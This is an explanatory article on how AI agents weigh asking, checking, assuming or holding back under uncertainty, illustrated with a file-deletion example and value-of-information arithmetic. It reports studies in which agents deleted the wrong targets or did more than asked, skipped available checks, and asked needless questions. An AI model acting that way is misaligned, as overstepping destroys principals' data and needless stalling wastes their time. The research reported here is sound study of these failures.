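# When an AI Agent Should Ask, Assume or Hold Back: Four Kinds of Uncertainty

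## Four things an agent can be unsure about

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as reading files, running commands, querying databases and sending messages. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Principals tend to write brief instructions that leave a lot out, as people do with colleagues, so an agent often doesn't know something relevant to its next step. It can look for the answer, ask the principal, go ahead on an assumption, or choose a step that does little damage if the assumption is wrong. Decision theorists and scholars of language studied versions of this choice long before language models existed, but it matters more now because agents can delete things.

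*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,208 versions of routine maintenance requests, such as deleting stale branches or clearing a build cache. Many were vague about the target ("the old one"). Across five pairings of agent software and model, the agent acted on the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The researchers had switched off human approval of each action, so these rates describe unsupervised agents. Approval might not have caught many of the errors, though, since Anthropic reports that users of its Claude Code agent approve 93% of permission requests.

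### One instruction, four gaps

Suppose an operations manager writes to an agent, "Delete the old customer exports before Friday's audit." The exports are files of customer records that staff have copied from the company's database over the years, and they fill a dozen dated folders on a shared drive. The instruction leaves at least four things unclear.

The agent may not know whether a nightly job still reads one of the folders. This is *world-state uncertainty*, because the answer is a fact about the company's systems and doesn't depend on what the manager had in mind. The request also has *linguistic ambiguity*, which means its words allow more than one reading. "Old" could mean everything from before this year, everything past the company's retention period, or every export that a newer one has replaced, and the agent would delete a different set of folders under each reading.

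The auditors may want a record of what the company deleted, when, and on whose authority. If they do, an agent that removes exactly the right folders but keeps no record has still failed. The task description was clear but left out a requirement, so the agent has an *underspecified goal*. Even with all of that settled, the agent may not know whether the manager wants to free as much space as possible or leave a few borderline folders in place as a margin of safety. If either result would pass the audit, the agent faces an *unknown preference*, meaning it cannot tell which of several acceptable results its principal would rather have.

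### Where the answer lies

These distinctions matter because the answers are in different places. The scheduler's configuration will show whether a nightly job reads the folder, and the manager may well not know. The manager does know what "old" meant. Whether a deletion record is needed depends on what the audit requires, which might be in a retention policy or in a letter from the auditors that the manager has never opened. There may be no answer yet on how to weigh space against safety, because the manager has never thought about it. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) similarly argues that chatbot users can usually clarify what they are trying to do but may not know the missing details either.

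An agent can respond in four broad ways. It can investigate with its own tools. It can ask a clarifying question, one whose answer could change what it does. It can adopt a default, the choice it makes when nobody has specified one. Or it can take a conservative action, one that does little damage under every plausible reading, such as archiving folders instead of deleting them. The agent should investigate the nightly job. It should ask what "old" means if the context doesn't settle it and the answer is worth the interruption. Decision theorists call the worth of such an answer the value of information. For the deletion record, the agent may need to search for the policy first, then ask if it finds nothing. Asking about the preference may only push the manager into inventing an answer, so a sensible default is often better.

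Agents can fail by looking for missing information in the wrong place. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who wants a later flight. One agent rightly asks about the customer's preference, but also asks for a ticket number that its tools could have retrieved. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights, never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong one. The researchers also sorted 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by where the missing information was. It was in the world for 89.1% of the steps and with the user for 10.9%. The setting probably explains much of this difference, since customer service involves looking up many orders and the researchers count company policy, as well as facts about the situation, as part of the world. Even so, an agent that asks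 the user whenever it is unsure would ask many questions it could have answered itself.

An agent can sometimes act without resolving its uncertainty about preferences, and *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when it should. Each complete set of preferences that fits what the agent knows has its own list of acceptable actions. If some action is on every list, the agent should take it. If every list has at least one action but no action is on all of them, the agent should ask. If the constraints (the limits on how the task may be done) rule out every action, learning more about preferences cannot help, so the agent should propose the least disruptive permitted change to a constraint.

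Compressing the borderline folders might meet the condition in the exports example. A manager who cares about space would accept deleting or compressing them, and one who cares about safety would accept compressing them or leaving them alone. The agent can therefore compress them without knowing which kind of manager it has. Now suppose the manager has also told it to get the drive below one terabyte, but the retention policy requires the company to keep two. Asking about preferences won't make the files fit, so somebody has to relax the target or the policy.

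Recent models are poor at noticing when they can proceed. Li, Lin and colleagues built pairs of scheduling, allocation, apartment-choice and matching puzzles in which only one of each pair needed an intervention. GPT-6-Astra made 321 wrong or unreadable decisions, including 303 on puzzles where it should simply have acted. Claude-5-Sonnet made 551, including 468 on such puzzles. This looks like the opposite of what Ji and colleagues found with maintenance agents, but the set-ups may account for much of the difference. The puzzles listed asking among a few possible answers, whereas the maintenance agents had live tools and no such list. A model's readiness to ask evidently also depends on how its instructions are worded. On another set of paired puzzles, GPT-6-Astra got both puzzles in a pair right 76.67% of the time under the original instructions and 98.33% when the instructions specified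 the form of the answer.

### Uncertainty that information can and cannot reduce

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have an older way of dividing uncertainty, into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance and cannot be removed by further information, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced by learning more. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing a coin toss with an unfamiliar word. Someone about to toss a fair coin cannot know whether it will land heads or tails. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up.

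Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty breaks down once an agent can talk to someone. The distinction is meant to guide the agent, which should gather information if a doubt is epistemic, or stop looking and act on the probabilities if it is aleatoric. Suppose the agent is unsure what "old" means and has only the manager's one sentence to go on. Further study of that sentence will not settle the meaning, so the doubt looks aleatoric. Strictly speaking, a reply from the manager would not reduce that uncertainty, because the agent would then be predicting from different evidence, the longer conversation. Yet the agent could ask, and the answer would remove the doubt, so it also looks epistemic. Either description can be correct, depending on whether the person describing the situation counts the agent's next question as part of it.

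Engineers had run into the same difficulty earlier. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatoric if not. Kirchhof and colleagues apply this to chatbots, where a doubt is epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking, then aleatoric, then epistemic again if the agent thinks of another question. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already warned that the two terms depend on context. The critique is therefore compatible with the careful version of the theory, but that version assumes a fixed setting, and an agent changes its setting every time it asks a question or opens a file.

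Kirchhof and colleagues also show that the definitions conflict before any conversation starts. Suppose a learner has worked out that a trick coin lands either always heads or always tails, but not which. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree would say the learner's uncertainty is at its maximum, while those who count the remaining hypotheses would say it is close to zero.

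The labels can even swap places. Li, Zhang and colleagues have a model guess several interpretations of the user's goal and, for each interpretation *k*, estimate a probability distribution *p*ₖ over the next action. Writing *p̄* for the average of these distributions and *H* for entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are), they split the total doubt in two:

*H*(*p̄*) = [*H*(*p̄*) − average of *H*(*p*ₖ)] + average of *H*(*p*ₖ)

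The bracket measures how much the agent's choice of action depends on how it interprets the goal. The last term measures the uncertainty about what to do that remains once the goal is fixed. Suppose "old" has two equally likely readings, and the agent would be certain which folder to start on under each reading, but the folders differ. The bracket is then one bit and the last term is zero, so the agent should ask what "old" means. If instead both readings point to the same folder, but the agent is evenly split between deleting it and keeping it for the nightly job, the bracket is zero and the last term is one bit, so the agent should check the scheduler.

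This is a sensible way to decide where to look. But Li, Zhang and colleagues call the bracketed term aleatoric, which means that information cannot reduce it, even though their agent asks the user in order to reduce it. The standard decomposition in machine learning applies the same arithmetic to candidate models instead of candidate goals, and it calls the disagreement term epistemic. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the words as working labels, which is probably the most anyone can do with them here.

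There is less agreement on what should replace the old pair. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think two categories are too few to cover all the quantities researchers want to discuss, and would start from the decision the agent faces. They define uncertainty as the loss an agent expects even when it takes the best action given its beliefs. If the agent can't tell whether a folder dates from 2019 or 2020, but both count as old on any reading, it has no uncertainty for this task. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) calls for tracking how uncertainty changes over a whole interaction instead of scoring the final answer. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompts a model to report doubt about the request separately from doubt about its action. Kirchhof and colleagues would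 keep the old terms for training models, where they still help in choosing which data to collect, as long as authors define them.

### How experiments label the gaps

Experimenters mostly sort gaps by what is missing from the instruction, because they need categories they can manipulate. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) removes pieces of information from tasks that agents could already do at least in part, and labels each piece as *goal*, *constraint*, *input* or *context*. Goal covers what to produce and what counts as finished, and constraint covers rules, thresholds and methods. Input covers which file or data source to use, and context covers background such as jargon and company conventions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) uses the same four labels. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) merges input into context and divides each of the three remaining labels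 into ambiguous and missing information.

| Kind of uncertainty | In the example | Where the answer lies | Nearest experimental label |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-state uncertainty | Does a nightly job still read a folder? | The company's systems | Input or context, loosely |
| Linguistic ambiguity | Which exports count as "old"? | The principal's head | Constraint for Pu and colleagues; the ambiguous form of any label for Huang and colleagues |
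| Underspecified goal | Must a deletion record exist? | The demands of the audit | Goal, sometimes constraint |
| Unknown preference | Save space or keep a margin? | The principal's head, or nowhere yet | None; sometimes constraint |

The fit is loose, and worst in the top and bottom rows. The nightly job was never in the manager's instruction, so no one removed it, and Pu and colleagues leave gaps in the environment itself to future work. They also set aside requests with several valid interpretations, and they count eliciting preferences among these. Their examples are not entirely consistent with this. They list "Book a reasonable flight" as missing a constraint, the traveller's budget, though many travellers would call that a preference. They also class time ranges as constraints, so "old" would go there, while "latest" falls under input.

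Still, the labels distinguish kinds of missing information that have different effects. When Huang and colleagues left out the goal, agents completed 13.8% of tasks, compared with 77.0% when they had full instructions. When the constraints were left out, agents completed 77.5%, but every completed run broke a rule. The scoring is harsh because it counts rules that nobody had told the agent, though an audit would count them too.

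Ji and colleagues use a different classification, based on how clearly the request identifies the action, how clearly it identifies the target, and how far the damage could spread. The table has no row for the last of these, which concerns how much harm a wrong guess would do. That harm can be large or small for any of the four kinds of uncertainty.

The four kinds of uncertainty also overlap. If a written company policy defines old exports as those past 24 months, the agent can look up what "old" means, provided the manager was using the word in that sense. Misreading a word can also lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal. Gulati and colleagues describe an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before learning that its user meant fiscal quarters. Archiving the folders would itself be a violation if the audit checks whether the company still holds the data, even though it seems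 a safe choice when the agent doesn't know the manager's preference.

When a request has several gaps, Li, Zhang and colleagues have their system settle doubts about the goal before doubts about the world, because which facts are worth checking may depend on what the user wants. For the exports, that would mean asking what "old" means before tracing which jobs read which folders. The agent might still look quickly at the drive first. If every folder is from 2019, every reading of "old" covers the same files, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

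## Working out whether a question is worth its cost

If the agent has looked at the drive and still can't tell what "old" means, it has to weigh a minute or two of the manager's time against the chance of deleting the wrong files. With a few simplifying assumptions, it can do this in one line of algebra.

### The basic rule

Suppose the doubt comes down to two folders. The manager wants one deleted and the other kept, and the agent's first guess about which is which is right with probability *p*. Deleting the right folder gains *G*, and deleting the wrong one loses *L*. A question costs *c*, which covers the manager's effort in reading and answering it as well as any delay. An agent that acts on its guess can expect, on average,

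*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

An agent that asks and gets a reliable answer always deletes the right folder, and ends up with *G* − *c*. Asking therefore beats acting when

(1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*) > *c*

The left-hand side is the value of information for this question. The answer helps only if the agent's guess was wrong, which has probability 1 − *p*. In that case, the answer avoids the loss *L* and secures the gain *G*, so it is worth *G* + *L*.

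Suppose an agent is 80% sure which folder to delete. Deleting the right one saves staff 10 minutes of tidying, deleting the wrong one means someone spends 40 minutes rebuilding it from the database, and a question takes 2 minutes of staff time. Acting without asking saves 8 − 8 = 0 minutes on average, while asking saves 10 − 2 = 8. If the drive keeps deleted files for a month, so that undoing a mistake takes only 3 minutes, acting saves 7.4 minutes on average. Asking still saves more if the question takes 2 minutes, but not if it takes 3, because it then saves only 7.

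Equivalently, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − *c*/(*G* + *L*). If a question takes 2 minutes, that threshold is 96% when a mistake wastes 40 minutes and about 85% when it wastes 3. An agent that is 90% sure should ask in the first case and act in the second, so no fixed confidence threshold suits both. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in tuning thresholds for a guessing game, where the best confidence threshold was 0.9 when the penalty for each question was small and 0.5 when it was ten times as large.

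The agent may also have a safer option, such as archiving both folders, which clears the drive at once and leaves the manager to sort them out later. If archiving is sure to be worth 8.5 minutes, it is better than asking, which is worth 8. Even a perfect answer would then improve the result by only 1.5 minutes, less than the 2 minutes lost by asking. The agent should always compare asking with its best option without an answer, and the formula does this only when that option is to act on the guess. Suppose a mistake lost 60 minutes and archiving were impossible. The answer's value under the formula would be 14 minutes. But acting on the guess would lose 4 minutes on average, so the agent should leave both folders alone if it can't ask, and the answer would be worth only 10 minutes.

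The manager may also misremember and give a wrong answer. If the manager is right 95% of the time and a mistake again wastes 40 minutes, asking and then following the answer yields 9.5 − 2 − 2 = 5.5 minutes. Gross's lecture notes for engineers, *Value of Information*, call an expert who is always correct a clairvoyant. The value of a clairvoyant's answer is the most anyone should spend to get a real expert's answer. Here that limit is 10 minutes, and the manager's fallible answer is worth 7.5 before subtracting the 2 minutes for asking.

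An agent should trust a surprising answer somewhat less. If the manager names the folder the agent expected to keep, the manager has about an 83% chance of being right. Deleting that folder is then worth only 1.3 minutes on average, so an agent that can archive both folders should do that even after asking.

### From decision analysis to software assistants

The general method comes from decision analysis, and the usual references are Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's paper "Information Value Theory" (1966). In the notation of Dong and colleagues, *b* stands for the agent's beliefs, V(*b*) for the expected value of the best action given those beliefs, and *b*ᵧ for its beliefs after hearing answer *y*. The value of a question *q* is

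VoI(*q*) = Σᵧ P(*y*) V(*b*ᵧ) − V(*b*)

To value a question, the agent imagines each possible answer, works out how well it could do after hearing it, averages the results by how likely the answers are, and subtracts how well it could do now. If the same action is best whatever the answer, the question is worth nothing. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, the question's value before subtracting its cost can't be negative, because the agent can still do what it would have done without asking.

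*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a software assistant that read the email a user had open in Microsoft Outlook. LookOut used a text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. The value of each option depends on whether the user wants help.

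Suppose, using made-up values on Horvitz's scale from zero to one, that going ahead is worth 1 to a user who wants help and 0 to one who doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0.2 to the first user and 1 to the second, and asking is worth 0.8 to either. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants help is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and 80%, and go ahead if it is above 80%. These thresholds depend on the situation. Unwanted help is more annoying to someone absorbed in another task, so LookOut should require a higher probability before going ahead. Someone in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, so it should go ahead at a lower probability.

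Horvitz didn't assume that the designers would know these values for every user, so LookOut let users change the defaults or set the two thresholds directly. He also recommended "doing less" when in doubt, but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify a meeting time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

### A shared goal that only the user knows

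LookOut had one yes-or-no question to settle, but a request in ordinary language can have many possible meanings, and the user can correct the agent after it acts. This can be modeled as an *assistance game*, in which a person and an agent share a goal but the agent starts out unsure what it is. Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan introduced the framework in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

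Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, adapt it to conversations. Their game specifies:

- the possible states, each of which combines the condition of the outside world with the conversation so far;
- the actions open to the user and to the agent, including messages;
- how each action changes the state;
- the possible intents, one of which the user really has;
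- a reward that both players share, which depends on how well the final state fits the user's intent, minus the user's costs in reading questions, writing answers and receiving wrong actions;
- the probabilities of the various intents and starting conditions before anyone speaks.

The user and agent share a reward, so the user's effort lowers the agent's reward too. The agent gets no bonus for asking or for being certain, so a question is worthwhile only if it leads to a better result later. In the model, the user can also correct a wrong action. Earlier researchers studying clarification generally assumed that the conversation ended once the assistant had acted, so every mistake was final and questions may have looked more valuable than they are.

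To find the agent's best strategy, the researchers assume a model of how the user behaves. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the agent can't see part of the state, here the user's intent. Nobody can solve it exactly when the intents and messages can be any text, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a procedure in which, before each step, a language model estimates the value of asking and the value of acting.

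### How REVOIR decides

The REVOIR experiments included the ambiguous question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The user might mean the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or one of the television versions. REVOIR has a language model write five guesses at what the user means and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. It then scales the scores to add up to one and uses them as probabilities.

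The model then drafts five possible questions. For each question, it writes the reply that a user with each of the five intents would give. For each reply, it updates its estimate of the user's intent as if the user had sent it, drafts the answer it would then give, and scores that answer against the possible intents. The estimated value of asking is the average score minus the cost of the question and the reply.

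REVOIR estimates the value of acting in a similar way, by drafting an answer from its current beliefs and scoring it against each intent. If the user can correct the answer, REVOIR also simulates the correction and a second attempt. It sets the chance of a correction at one minus the probability of its leading guess, so if it gives the 1947 film 60%, the chance of a correction is 40%. If the best question has a higher value than acting, REVOIR asks it. Otherwise, it acts. It repeats the whole procedure after each reply.

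The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous queries and their possible meanings. One language model played the user and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, there wasn't much room to improve. Answering immediately scored 0.495, while a version that only had to rephrase the correct answer scored 0.619. When the researchers penalised all but short messages, REVOIR scored 0.537 after an average of 1.9 questions. ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, scored 0.541 after 3.8 questions. REVOIR's answers were about as good as ReAct's, with half as many questions. It also processed about four times as much text, which is a good trade if the user's time is worth more than the computer's. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B and with GPT-5.4-mini, it also gave better answers than ReAct.

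REVOIR also relied on corrections when they were available. With a larger word allowance, it asked an average of 4.0 questions when its first answer ended the conversation. When the user could correct it, it asked 1.7 questions and received 1.3 corrections, so the user had to step in less often overall. This fits the basic rule, since a mistake does less harm when it is easy to correct. ReAct asked slightly more questions when corrections were possible, even though each question was then less useful.

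Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly, with some reasoning, than with any of the interactive methods, because it gave long answers that covered several meanings at once. For the Santa question, it listed actors from four versions. The scoring favoured these answers because it didn't penalise length, but covering several meanings is still a sound idea. A list takes a few seconds to read and works under most interpretations, much as archiving both folders does. An agent can't do this when it has to delete one folder and keep the other.

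The second test, ADAPT, involves household tasks such as making an omelette in a text-based simulated kitchen. The user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score is the percentage of these preferences that the agent satisfies. The results for the other methods come from the original ADAPT paper, which used the same model, Llama-3.1-70B. "Familiar" users are those whose preferences were available for training or as examples.

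| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples, beliefs about whole sets of preferences | 35.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–2.3 |
| REVOIR, no examples, a separate belief about each preference | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
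| REVOIR, with examples, a separate belief about each preference | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned model, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It did this even though it had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other methods could also ask while cooking.

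The decision rule doesn't fully explain REVOIR's results, though. When REVOIR had no examples and assigned probabilities to complete sets of preferences, it did no better than ReAct. Giving each preference its own probability raised its score by about 16 points, and adding examples raised it by about 7 more. Both changes improved the agent's beliefs without changing the rule for asking. The rule probably explains why REVOIR asked so few questions, and better beliefs explain much of why two were enough.

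More reasoning didn't have the same effect. At higher reasoning effort under ReAct, GPT-5.4-mini asked fewer questions, and very few at any setting above "low". Its answers didn't improve steadily either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suspect that the model used the extra reasoning to compose its answer instead of checking whether it had understood the question. They saw similar trends in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. All three are small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

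### Less uncertainty, same decision

Many systems choose questions by *information gain*, the expected reduction in entropy from an answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal, and this score can also serve as a training signal. Information gain is convenient because it doesn't require an estimate of how much harm a mistake would do, but an answer can make an agent much surer of something without improving its decision.

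Suppose one of eight colleagues created the two folders, and the agent considers each equally likely. Asking who did would remove three bits of uncertainty. Asking which folder to delete would remove only 0.72 bits, because the agent is already 80% sure. An agent that maximises information gain would therefore ask about the colleague, even though the answer wouldn't change which folder it deletes, while knowing which folder to delete is worth 10 minutes. An agent that counts only uncertainty about the user's goal would avoid this mistake but could still make subtler ones, such as asking what "old" means when every reading covers the same folders.

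Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the gain from asking equals the information gain if REVOIR's reward for a good result is replaced with the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the user's intent, and asking carries no penalty. An agent that maximises information gain therefore behaves as if its only task were to become certain of the user's intent. That is nearly right in a guessing game, where every wrong guess is equally bad. On CondAmbigQA, a version of REVOIR that used information gain gave answers almost as good as the original's but asked more questions. At the largest word allowance, it asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536, while the original asked 5.6 and scored 0.553.

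*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents pick out the facts that matter. In its 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses, a simulated operator knew facts missing from the agent's request and records. Because these are optimisation problems, a solver could compute how much each fact mattered. The paper measured this as *regret*, the worst loss that the safest plan can still suffer if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. Regret is zero if one plan is best either way.

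A task about blending sweets shows why a fact can be important and still not be worth asking about. If the agent has an outdated price for glucose syrup, it expects a profit of $3,250 when the best possible profit is $2,800. But the best recipe is the same at either price, so the regret is zero and no question could raise the profit. An outdated price for maltose does change the best recipe, so that price is worth asking about.

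For many of the facts that changed the plan, the researchers added a twin, a fact that sounded just as important but changed nothing. In one task, vehicle 1 had to return by 10:00, which changed the best routes, while vehicle 2 had to return by 10:40, which didn't. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. On the larger tasks, the gap between these rates disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these, more than on smaller ones, but still learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

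These gaps in knowledge ruined many plans. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of tasks, and the other three models did worse. When the models were given every fact in advance, their rates fell to between 5% and 28%. The operator answered only questions about specific objects, so it would not answer "any other constraints?" A real dispatcher might well have done so, and the failure rates would then be lower. However, this rule doesn't explain why the models learned the twins nearly as often as the facts that mattered.

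### When the numbers are guesses

An agent may not have trustworthy values for *p*, *L* and *c*, but it often doesn't need precise ones. In the two-folder example, with *p* = 0.8, *G* = 10 and *c* = 2, asking beats acting on the guess for any *L* above zero, so the agent doesn't have to know whether rebuilding a folder takes 20 minutes or 60. If rebuilding takes 40 minutes, the question is worth asking as long as it takes less than 10. Small errors in these values matter only when the options are nearly equal, and then the wrong choice is only slightly worse.

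Overconfidence is more serious than underconfidence. Suppose the agent is 97% confident in guesses that are right only 80% of the time. It acts and gets 0 on average, when asking would have yielded 8. If it is instead 80% confident in guesses that are right 99% of the time, it asks and gets 8, when acting would have yielded 9.5 on average. If mistakes do a lot of harm, an agent that can't trust its confidence should lower its estimate a little.

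Dong and colleagues tested an agent that estimates the value of each question much as REVOIR does, then subtracts a fixed cost. Using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The models' probabilities were fairly accurate when they guessed animals but less so when they diagnosed diseases, where accuracy mattered more because the researchers had made a correct answer worth ten times as much.

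The agent also failed when the cost per question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of animals and diseases, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05 per question. At 0.10, it lost by 0.90 points to an agent with a simple confidence threshold. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, because it asks only when it expects the benefit to exceed the cost. This agent probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

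It is also hard to estimate how much a question burdens the user. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same penalty, and acknowledge that this is a crude model of human effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have users state how many words they are willing to read and write, so a short question carries no penalty. Neither method accounts for a fifth question being more irritating than the first, or for a question reaching a manager during a meeting. Horvitz let users set the penalties, so at least the person who bears the burden estimates it.

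An agent can also be wrong about how people will reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with a simulated user who brushed off a fifth of its requests for clarification with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." When the agent's answer ended the conversation, REVOIR still gave the best answers of the methods tested. REVOIR's simulated users correct a wrong answer with a sentence that points towards what they meant. But when Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan rejected it or hinted at the problem without supplying the missing fact. An ordinary simulated operator left the fact out only 7% of the time. If real users behave like those 19 people, acting first and waiting for a correction is less attractive than REVOIR's estimates suggest.

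Even accurate estimates give only an average. A principal may reasonably want a firm limit on the risk of irreversible harm, which this rule doesn't provide.

### Questions that pay off only together

REVOIR and the agent built by Dong and colleagues both estimate how well they could act after the next answer, as if it were the last one they would get. They can therefore miss questions that are useful only in combination.

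Suppose an agent may delete a folder only if the auditors and the legal department have both released it. Each has done so with probability one half. Deleting the folder saves 10 minutes if both have released it and loses 40 if either hasn't, while leaving it alone neither saves nor loses time. The manager knows both answers, and each question takes 1 minute. If the agent asks whether the auditors have released the folder and the answer is yes, the chance that both have is only one half, so deleting it would lose 15 minutes on average. The agent would leave the folder alone whatever the answer, so the first question looks worthless and the agent never asks it.

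Yet it is worth asking about the auditors, and then about the legal department if the first answer is "yes". This plan leads to a safe deletion a quarter of the time, which is worth 2.5 minutes on average. The agent needs the second question only half the time, so the questions take 1.5 minutes on average, leaving a net gain of one minute.

In Tang and colleagues' vehicle-routing task, the regret from not knowing a fact depended on what else the agent knew. A 25-minute limit on passengers' rides had a regret of zero for an agent that knew only the records, but 0.141 for one that knew all the other hidden facts. For vehicle 1's deadline, the regret fell from 0.353 to 0.007. An agent that ranked its questions once, at the start, would put the deadline first and leave the ride limit out. Re-estimating after every answer, as REVOIR does, fixes part of this, but it can't help an agent that never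 asks a first question. Re-estimating also matters during longer tasks, where, as Gulati and colleagues point out, the value of a question should depend on when the agent asks it.

Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation. Five candidate questions with five simulated replies each make 25 imagined exchanges, and a second round for each of those makes 625. The agent can avoid this by putting related questions in one message. It can then treat "Have the auditors and the legal department both released this folder?" as a single question worth 2.5 minutes, which a method that looks only one step ahead will find.

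## Facts about the situation: look before asking

The agent can check the scheduler to see whether a nightly job still reads the export folders. This takes a few seconds and none of the manager's time, and the configuration is usually more reliable than anyone's memory. If the agent can look up a fact with its tools, it should normally do so before asking or assuming.

The rule for weighing questions shows how strong this presumption is. In the two-folder example, the agent needed 96% confidence to skip a 2-minute question when a mistake would waste 40 minutes. To skip a check that takes the equivalent of three seconds, it would need 99.9%.

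Agents often skip such checks. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failed runs in a simulated household and 30 in a set of simulated everyday apps. In 8 of the household runs and 11 of the app runs, the agent had acted without getting information it needed. It tended to treat looking as optional when it was confident, even if nothing in that environment justified the confidence.

Agents also ask users for facts they could look up. Li, Zhang and colleagues classified steps in customer-service tasks and found 645 at which the agent asked for identifiers or order details that its tools could have supplied, about one for every three steps at which it did need something from the customer. They then built a system that decides at each step whether to act, ask or check. With a small model, it completed an average of 28.2% of tasks across retail and airline service, compared with 25.2% when it could only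 ask, 22.9% when it could only check, and 17.4% for the model alone. Checking alone helped a lot with airline tasks but not at all with retail ones, so looking first doesn't remove the need to ask.

### Who could know the answer

Some facts are *checkable*, meaning the agent's tools can reveal them. The agent should look these up, but the sources may disagree. Suppose the scheduler lists the nightly job as disabled, but the access log shows that something read the folder last night. The scoring rules of *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, require an agent to report a contradiction like this and hold off on the disputed action. Silently picking one source counts as a failure. If the scheduler is down, the agent should report that it couldn't confirm whether the job is running.

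Other facts are *privately held*. For example, the manager may have promised a colleague yesterday to keep the 2022 folder until Monday. No search will turn this up, so the agent has to ask. Tang and colleagues list five reasons records miss facts that people know: nobody wrote down a standing rule, an accident happened this morning, news arrived after someone made the records, nobody has entered a recent change, or the record contains a mistake. An agent can use this list to think of specific questions, such as whether anyone has promised to keep a folder.

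Finally, some facts are *unknowable* for now. Nobody knows yet whether the auditors will ask to see the 2021 exports on Friday. If the agent asks the manager, it will get only a guess, though perhaps a better one than its own. The agent should act on the probabilities, choose a step that works either way, or wait. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the auditors want the folder, and that deleting it saves 10 minutes if they don't and wastes 40 if they do. Deleting it now saves 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 minutes on average. Waiting until after the audit, then deleting it only if the auditors didn't want it, saves 9, so waiting is better if the delay wastes less than 4 minutes. If the agent waits, it should tell the manager that it has kept the folder and why, because the manager wanted the folders gone before the audit. It should also make a note to check again on Friday evening, when the answer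 will be known.

### Records that have gone out of date

A check can also return an outdated answer. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave language models six one-line notes about a business and let them look up the sources of only two before making a decision. One note warned against reusing a certain discount. A newer record had withdrawn the warning, and any model that looked up the note's source would see the newer record.

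In the main run, models looked up the source of the outdated warning about one time in five, and 77% of their decisions followed the warning. When the experimenter replaced one of each model's two choices with that source, 145 of 150 decisions agreed with the current record, up from 34. However, an agent usually doesn't know which note matters, as the experimenter did.

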